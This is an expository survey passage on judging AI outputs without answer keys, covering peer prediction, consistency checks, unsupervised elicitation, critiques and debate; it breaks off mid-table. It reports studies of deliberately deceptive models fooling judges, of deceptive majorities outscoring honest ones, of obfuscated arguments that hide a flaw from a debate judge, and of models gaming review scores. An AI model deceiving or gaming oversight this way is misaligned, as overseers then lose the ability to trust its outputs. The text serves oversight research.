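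The surprisingly popular rule can even choose a mistake that most people have avoided. Suppose a tenth of the researchers in a field believe a false theory and, knowing that few others do, predict 10% support for it. The rest have barely heard of the theory and predict 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, below the actual 10%, so the rule chooses the false theory. Choosing the minority's answer would be right if they had better evidence, but the votes and predictions would look the same if they had merely persuaded one another. The method assumes shared background beliefs, which these two groups don't have.

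Honest reports are most useful when the question is about opinion. If a hospital wants to know how many psychiatrists think a chatbot's reply needs a disclaimer, their sincere opinions are the answer.

### Using the idea on language models

Researchers have extended the idea from short answers to whole texts. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, use it to score reviews of scientific papers. A language model estimates how likely the wording of one review is, first on its own and then after reading another review of the same paper. The second review's score is

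$$\ln P(\text{first review} \mid \text{second review}) - \ln P(\text{first review})$$

The average of this score over many pairs of reviews estimates their mutual information. Two reviews of the same paper partly predict each other just because they share a topic and perhaps a style. Xu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite all the reviews in one style. In a stricter version, they also give the language model the paper's abstract before it makes either estimate, so repeating the abstract doesn't raise a review's score.

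They tested these scores on about 180 instructor-graded reviews that students had written of one another's project proposals. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.30 without rewriting, 0.43 with rewriting and 0.48 for the stricter version. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when it graded the reviews directly.

But GPT-4o was easier to fool. The researchers took human reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, altered or replaced them, and measured how many standard deviations the average score moved.

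| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | Stricter mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Substituting an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Adding meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o was better than the mutual-information score at detecting missing content, but it favored reviews by an AI that had not read the paper. This is a serious flaw in a judge of reviews, and the mutual-information score did not have it.

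Several large models initially outscored human reviewers, but human reviewers ranked first once the researchers also gave the scoring model a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' own authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI models had been gaining points by repeating the authors' remarks, which human reviewers often don't bother to do.

### Catching deceptive models

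*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the same kind of score to answers from AI models that may be trying to deceive. A small model predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant earns points if their answer improves the prediction.

In their main training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and one of the four was told to deceive. The predicting model had only 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

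A small predictor can succeed because it depends on the answers it reads from other participants. An honest answer helps it a lot, and a misleading one hurts it a lot. Those answers add little for a strong model, which can largely work out the answer by itself. In the researchers' tests, AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

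The results were weaker when Qiu and colleagues checked whether individual answers with higher scores were more often correct. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness.

| Size of the predicting or judging model | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

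With the largest predictor, higher-scoring answers were more often wrong. The researchers point out that correlations with a simple right or wrong are bound to be fairly low, but that doesn't explain why the sign changes. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers recommend choosing the predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the method then needs a small answer key, and its users have to assume that the same predictor will suit the harder questions.

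The method can also reward deception if enough participants deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. A smaller predictor worked better, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest score, if all the models have the same background beliefs. A second theorem allows different beliefs if there are many participants and many predictors. The main experiments used far fewer, so the theorem does not guarantee their success, which is evidence only from the models tested. The proofs also assume that each model either reports its own answer or disguises it, so they do not cover models that follow a shared cue such as length.

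### Surprisingly popular answers from AI models

The surprisingly popular rule has been less useful with AI models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, under their assumptions, the rule does no better on average than majority vote. They think this is because language models have weaker shared biases than human crowds, so there is less for the rule to correct. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results from Kohli's nine judges, who were unanimously wrong far more often than independent judges would have been.

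Ai and colleagues' version of the rule may also be part of the reason. They estimated what others would answer from how often the models agreed across a whole set of questions, after shuffling the answer labels, instead of asking the models directly. Such estimates can't show that people or models expect a particular question to attract a particular wrong answer, and the rule needs that information to catch the mistake about Philadelphia. Ai and colleagues also proposed their own rule, which reverses some of the original reasoning and beat majority vote in all their tests.

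A panel can also be too small for the original rule. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had marks from only three AI models, so it instead averaged the models' predictions and chose the mark with the most predicted support. This method no longer identifies a surprising answer, and the paper describes the results as exploratory.

### When the participants are copies

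Copies of one model should come close to meeting the assumption that evaluators share background beliefs, because they learned from the same data. But in the proof example, one reviewer's report helps to predict another's only because both have examined the same proof. One copy's report can also help to predict another's because the copies have the same weights. If the model has a misconception, a copy that repeats it will help to predict what the other copies say, and a copy that happens to get the question right may score worse, even if every copy is honest.

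Xu and colleagues warn that in the extreme case where every review they compared came from GPT-4o, their method might wrongly rank GPT-4o as the best reviewer. Copies of the same model may also easily settle on the same low-effort cue without communicating, since they are likely to respond in similar ways.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a mutual-information reward that honest answers maximise, but a model that consistently swaps "true" and "false" earns just as much. An organiser can detect a swap by asking a few questions whose answers are known. A shared misconception is harder to detect because those questions have to test for that particular mistake.

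Qiu and colleagues checked whether their method merely rewards answers that resemble each other. They mixed honest and deceptive models from three families, and the small predictors could still tell the honest models from the deceptive ones. This makes it less likely that similarity explains all their results. But the deception was deliberate, so the test doesn't show what happens when honest models from different companies share a mistake, which Kohli found to be common.

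Organisers can make the participants' evidence more independent even if they can't make the models more independent. One copy could check a report's citations while another reruns its analysis, without either seeing the other's work. The copies would still share habits of reasoning, so it would also help to compare their verdicts with those of people who had examined the report themselves. Organisers could plant errors in reports to test whether the copies that score best are the ones that find mistakes.

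## Checking whether answers are consistent with one another

Evaluators who share a mistake will agree with one another, but the mistake may still conflict with something else they believe. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so anyone can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing how good the team is.

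Testers run a *consistency check* by asking related questions and looking for answers that can't all be right. The answers in this table are invented.

| Check | Questions | Answers that can't all be right |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | Will women hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? | 30% and 80% |
| A part and the whole | Will Argentina win the World Cup? Will it survive the group stage? | 50% and 40% |
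| Conditional probabilities | Will A happen? If A happens, will B? Will both happen? | 50%, 40% and 35%, since 50% × 40% is 20% |
| Rewording | Will Cavendish bananas fall below 50% of world banana exports by 2035? Will they drop under half by then? | 20% and 45% |
| Equivalent positions | How good is this chess position for the player to move? How good is it if the players swap sides? | Winning and losing |

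AI judges can also fail consistency checks. A judge that prefers reply A to reply B should still prefer A when B comes first. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts on a whole set of rules with their verdicts on each rule separately, and finds that the two often conflict.

### A sure profit

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. If the forecasts are treated as prices, the model pays 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the model both bets collects 1.10, pays out 1 because exactly one bet wins, and keeps 0.10 whatever happens. The true probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one forecast is off by at least 5 percentage points.

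The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that a trader can find a sure profit, or *Dutch book*, exactly when a set of forecasts breaks the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a score by having a computer find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

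Here $p_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative when the trader sells the bet. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens under outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The result is also the smallest possible error in the worst forecast. In the example, the seller makes 0.10 on two bets, or 0.05 per bet.

In one test, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would land in one range, 38.33% for the next range up, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The first two forecasts add up to only 78.33%, so a trader betting at those odds could buy a one-dollar bet on each range, sell one on the combined range, and gain 3.34 cents whatever the return. At least one of the three forecasts is therefore off by 1.1 percentage points or more.

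### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find mistakes in systems that are better than any human judge, such as chess programs. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When they rotated or mirrored 200,000 boards without pawns, which makes no difference to the game, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela itself had recommended. A deliberate search found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate may only reflect a limited search.

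GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Its answers to reworded versions of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. The failure rate for conditional probabilities was 58.8%, but the researchers took the square root of the gap for this check, so a gap of just over 0.04, or 4 points, counted as a failure. Randomness in the answers explained less than a fifth of the large failures.

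The researchers also had the older GPT-3.5 make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused a suspect bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but it would be hard to defend both decisions.

### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

A forecaster that fails a consistency check is wrong somewhere, but it may still be more accurate than one that passes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined how closely consistency and accuracy are related. They collected 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 based on news articles, and used GPT-4o to write related questions for ten checks. Eight language models answered each question separately, and some answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

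The events happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also compute each forecaster's *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table gives the share of checks that OpenAI's o1-mini failed. A check counts as failed if the forecasts are at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The table also gives the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency and Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

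| Check | o1-mini's failures: forecasting sites | o1-mini's failures: news | Correlation: forecasting sites | Correlation: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten checks, including negation and rewording. It would fail the other three, including the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy, from 0.63 to 0.75, possibly because a cautious forecaster can pass the other seven without knowing much. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites.

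Models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. The models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined. With so few models, it is hard to tell how much consistency checks add to what testers could already predict from a model's general ability.

Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. By betting against a model's inconsistent answers, someone could guarantee a profit of between 0.2 cents per dollar staked, against the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents, against the least consistent. More consistent models were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from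 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. But its inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a stock at once. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) rated most models highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. Testers should ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can make its numbers add up without predicting the event any better.

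### Which answer to change

A failed consistency check doesn't show which answer is wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the conflict. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it worse.

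Adjusting two inconsistent forecasts equally so that they add up to 100% reduces their total squared error. For example, forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its absence become 55% and 45%. This lowers the total squared error by 0.005 whether the event happens (from 0.41 to 0.405) or not (from 0.61 to 0.605). However, if the event happens, the adjustment has made the forecast for the event itself worse, and that may be the only forecast anyone needed.

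Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to correct inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Moving each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Using a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts removed every conflict but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast in a group. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced conflicts among the forecasts by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The model also learned from past questions with known outcomes, so the gain did not come from consistency alone.

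A failed check proves a mistake only if the questions are related in the way testers think. If two versions of a question set slightly different deadlines, for example, different answers could both be right. Yuan and colleagues had AI models write and screen their related questions, then examined 50 approved groups of each kind by hand. They found no faulty groups, but with a sample of 50, the error rate could still be nearly 6%.

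### What a passed check leaves open

Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would pass every consistency check.

A model's answers can be consistent even when they follow from a plausible but false theory. For example, a medical model that wrongly predicts that a drug prevents strokes might give a trial an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, give lower chances to larger benefits, and produce the same figures however the question is worded. A consistency check would expose the mistake only if it connected the mistake to something the model gets right, such as how the drug affects blood pressure.

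If a model is trained to pass a consistency check, passing it is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove conflicts on particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but they did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Its failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

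Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself has a similar weakness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions that matched its most common answer, which raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 1.5 points. Selecting solutions that matched the right answer raised the score by 5.5 points, and selecting those that matched a consensus of other models raised it by 4.5. These figures come from single training runs. A plausible explanation for the smaller gain is that a model's most common answers include its systematic mistakes.

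Developers can train a model on some kinds of consistency check and keep others for testing. Passing a kind of check that the model wasn't trained on is better evidence that its answers are correct, although a model whose answers all follow from the same false theory could pass too.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also used consistency to find answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a model may contain information about what is true even when its output is false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for that information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

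1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "yes" and "no" themselves.
4. Train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to turn the activations into two probabilities, $p^+$ that the "yes" version is true and $p^-$ that the "no" version is true. Training minimises

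$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents a probe that always answers 50% from getting a perfect score.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, Burns and colleagues' method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. When they put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. The method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, so they reported the accuracy of whichever labelling scored better.

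Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula as well as truth does. For example, a probe could accept "yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters and "no" whenever it has an odd number. It would always give one answer a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, so both terms of the formula would be zero.

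"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can give consistent answers without tracking the right ones. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of film reviews, a probe meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones did no better than chance, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic test, the opinion of a character called Alice was added, and the probe learned to predict what Alice thought.

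### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes *internal coherence maximization*, a method that looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that a model can predict from one another. The method is meant to avoid relying on evaluators who can be misled, like those in the 2024 experiment that Jiaxin Wen led. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human ratings.

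1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually about eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other examples and their labels.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as "true" labels on two different answers to the same sum.
4. Score the whole set of labels. Keep the new label if the score rises, and sometimes even if it falls, though less often as the search goes on.
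5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples so that the search can correct them, then train the model on the finished labels.

The score is

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests", and the reverse of each. Calling the first two true and their reverses false creates no contradictions. Neither does the opposite labelling, but the model finds it less likely, so it scores lower.

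| Task | Coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

Each supplied label for the third task came from only one person, which may explain why training on those labels did worse. The blog posts are closest to the problem of judging outputs beyond human ability, because people judged only 60% of the posts correctly.

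Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model gave the scores, so they are only an indirect measure of how good the assistants' answers were.

The method succeeds mostly by predicting labels from one another. Without the penalty for contradictions, accuracy on misconceptions fell only moderately. On helpfulness, though, the search without the penalty nearly always gave every example the same label, which made the labels easy to predict from one another but useless.

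### When coherence finds the wrong answer

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that methods that use no supplied labels get their information from pretraining. In their account, these methods look for the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model, and the guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the model's predictions are close to the truth. If a model has learned one false theory well enough to predict all its consequences, the search may choose that theory. A misconception that is common in the training text does not always have this effect, as the 90.9% in the table shows, because the model may also learn from the same text that it is a misconception.

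The search also can't find a standard that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and, without revealing it, used their method to pick the better poem in each pair. The method did no better than guessing. It could also fail to find the standard of the psychiatrist who wanted every reply to carry a disclaimer, if the model associates good replies with something else.

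Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive variant of coherence maximization on harder data. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When they mixed maths solutions with political opinions, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions, which have no right answer, as to the maths.

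Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% safe, as real examples might be. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. They could see these failures because they had the right answers. Someone using the same methods to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice might learn that the methods had failed only after the system had done serious harm.

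## Using AI to help experts judge

Experts can use AI for part of the work and still make the final judgment themselves. An AI system can explain an answer, find relevant passages, point out possible faults, debate another system in front of the expert, or remove weak answers before the expert reviews the rest. All of these can save time, but whether they also improve the expert's judgment depends on what the expert can still check after using them.

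### Explanations and retrieved passages

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online to check answers that an AI model had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes. One group could read the whole article, another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording was closest to the answer, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

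| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Both tools saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people who read explanations missed far more errors. Their overall accuracy was still similar because most of the answers were right, so accepting nearly all of them worked fairly well.

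Relying on explanations would work badly on a hard task. If only one answer in ten were correct and people still accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates, an answer accepted after reading an explanation would be correct about 15% of the time, compared with 33% for one accepted after reading the passages.

The experiment tested a particularly one-sided kind of explanation. The researchers told participants that a different AI would judge whether each answer was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI that actually checked the answers might mislead people less.

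Participants trusted the explanations about as much as the passages, so asking them how much they trusted an explanation would not have revealed the problem. But those who read explanations put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

Passages should work well when the evidence for an answer is in one or two places, as it might be for the location of a study. They are less suitable for an answer that sums up a whole document, and three paragraphs can't show that a report has left something out. On the longer answers, people did better with the whole article than with explanations, and slightly better than with passages, though the second difference could be chance. The participants were not experts, and a specialist in the subject may be harder to mislead.

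### Combining human and AI verdicts

If people and AI make different mistakes, an organisation could send each question to whichever is more likely to get it right. Researchers call it *complementarity* when people and AI together do better than either alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined answers from GPT-5-mini with those of more than 420 people recruited online. The subjects included science, factual research, long texts and deception. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of about four questions, which is far too few to rule out luck.

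People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual rule achieved almost none of this potential gain because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

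Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

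Experts might add more than these participants did, especially on questions that require specialist knowledge. An organisation can estimate how much by having its experts and its AI judge the same planted items separately, then counting the items that only the experts got right. Combining the verdicts won't help much if there are hardly any such items. Even if there are many, the organisation still needs a way to recognise similar items in real work.

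### Critiques that point to faults

When an AI critiques an answer, it names a possible fault and the expert decides whether the fault is real. A weak AI model was much better at naming possible faults than at judging whole solutions. In the DeepFact study, experts handled most of the AI's challenges correctly.

Nie and colleagues used this difference to build OSVerify, the software they ran on the eleven OpenAI preprints. It separates searching for errors from deciding whether they matter.

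1. Split the solution into two parts, then split each part again unless it is already too small.
2. Have an AI model look for errors in the whole solution and in each part. The model always sees the full solution, because a step can look wrong out of context.
3. Ask a model 16 times about each suspected error whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. Give the solution the score of its worst suspected error, which is the share of the 16 answers that called that error serious. Reject the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

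The software uses the worst error instead of an average because a single serious error is enough to invalidate a proof.

Experts confirmed that the mistakes it found in the eleven preprints were real, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. It also found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

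Critiques work best when a fault is in one place and the expert can check it there. They are less likely to reveal omissions, because there is no faulty sentence to point to. All seven errors that Litvak's AI reviewers missed were omissions.

Experts should also not treat an absence of criticism as approval. Suppose half of a system's outputs contain a serious error, a critic finds the error in 60% of those, and the expert dismisses every false alarm. An output with no confirmed error still has a 29% chance of containing a serious one.

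### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that refuting a false claim would be easier than defending it. A system defending a wrong answer has to rely on at least one false statement, and its opponent needs to expose only one. Defending that statement may require more false ones, which the opponent can also attack.

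Debate also leaves the judge much less to check. Suppose two chess programs disagree about who is winning. A beginner can't examine every continuation, but can let the programs play on from that position and see who gives checkmate. In a debate about a proof, the judge might have to examine only the one step the debaters still dispute.

Early experiments were encouraging when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so some of the benefit may have come from the judges seeing the relevant passages.

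*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

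That is discouraging for expert review, because an expert judging an AI-written proof can usually read everything the debaters can but lacks the time or ability to assess it. The experiments give much weaker evidence that debate compensates for this lack.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) later tested debate with human judges who had strong opinions of their own. They judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with the single adviser, and it helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics.

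Two opposing explanations may not be enough unless the debaters respond to each other. People who saw GPT-5-mini's two best answers, with a separate argument for each, did not become reliably better at catching the AI's mistakes, but neither argument responded to the other. Irons and colleagues note that presenting a case for and against a claim has shown promise in fact-checking, although it reduces overreliance without eliminating it.

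Debate should work best when a wrong answer depends on a claim that the judge can check and the opponent knows is false. If the debaters share a misconception, neither will attack it.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest or mistaken debater gives a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and neither side can show which step is wrong.

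Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the conclusion depends on all of them. If the steps are independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. But an opponent who challenges any one step will be wrong 99% of the time, so a judge who sides with whoever wins the dispute over that step will usually accept the argument.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because a correct proof may also have 100 steps that nobody in the debate can fully verify. To the judge, it would look the same as a flawed one.

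Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two remedies. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), they designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more. The honest system must have an argument of manageable length whose steps people can check, so the method doesn't help when the system correctly identifies a conclusion as false but has no such argument against it.

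Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. In the example above, the estimator could give every step 99% and the conclusion 37% without locating the flaw. A prover that doesn't know which steps are right can't reliably show that any of those estimates is mistaken.

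The guarantee for this second method depends on an assumption the researchers call stability, that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. The 100-step argument fits this assumption poorly. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right instead of 99%, the conclusion's chance of being right would rise from 37% to about 90%, and few debaters could estimate a step that precisely. The method suits an argument with several independent lines of support better than one long chain. The result is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how well human judges would do with the method.

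### When experts dispute the parts

Debate and other methods that break a question into parts depend on eventually reaching parts that the judge can settle. This often happens in mathematics, because experts usually agree on whether a short step follows. In other fields, experts may still disagree about even the smallest parts.

In the psychiatrists' dispute about chatbot replies, for example, two AI systems could debate whether a reply is good and narrow the question to whether it needs a disclaimer. Experts A and C would then choose opposite sides. The debate would usefully clarify their disagreement, but its winner would depend on who judged it.

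Experts may also agree on most of the parts but disagree on the whole. If a research report has ten parts and two experts have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten. Even if they do, they may weigh the parts differently. Experts who agree on how a model behaved in each of twenty honesty tests can still disagree about what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere.

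An AI system may also choose parts that miss the question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each difficult question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual research, but made no difference on questions about deception. For example, when asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about deception. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. All these results come from 122 questions across eight datasets, so the exact figures are unreliable.

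Before using a method that splits a question into parts, evaluators can ask several experts whether settling all the proposed parts would settle the original question. If the experts say no, better answers to the parts won't help.

### Screening candidates before experts see them

An AI system can attempt a hard problem hundreds of times, but an expert may have time to read only a few of the attempts. A second AI system can screen them first. It wastes the expert's time if it passes a wrong answer, and it may lose a discovery if it rejects a correct one.

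For *UQ* (2025), Nie, Liu and colleagues collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted AI models to screen possible answers, but first tested the screening on a different set of very hard questions with known answers. Five models gave 500 answers to the test questions, and only 65 were correct. The table converts some of the published percentages into numbers of answers.

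| Screening method | Passed | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 386 |
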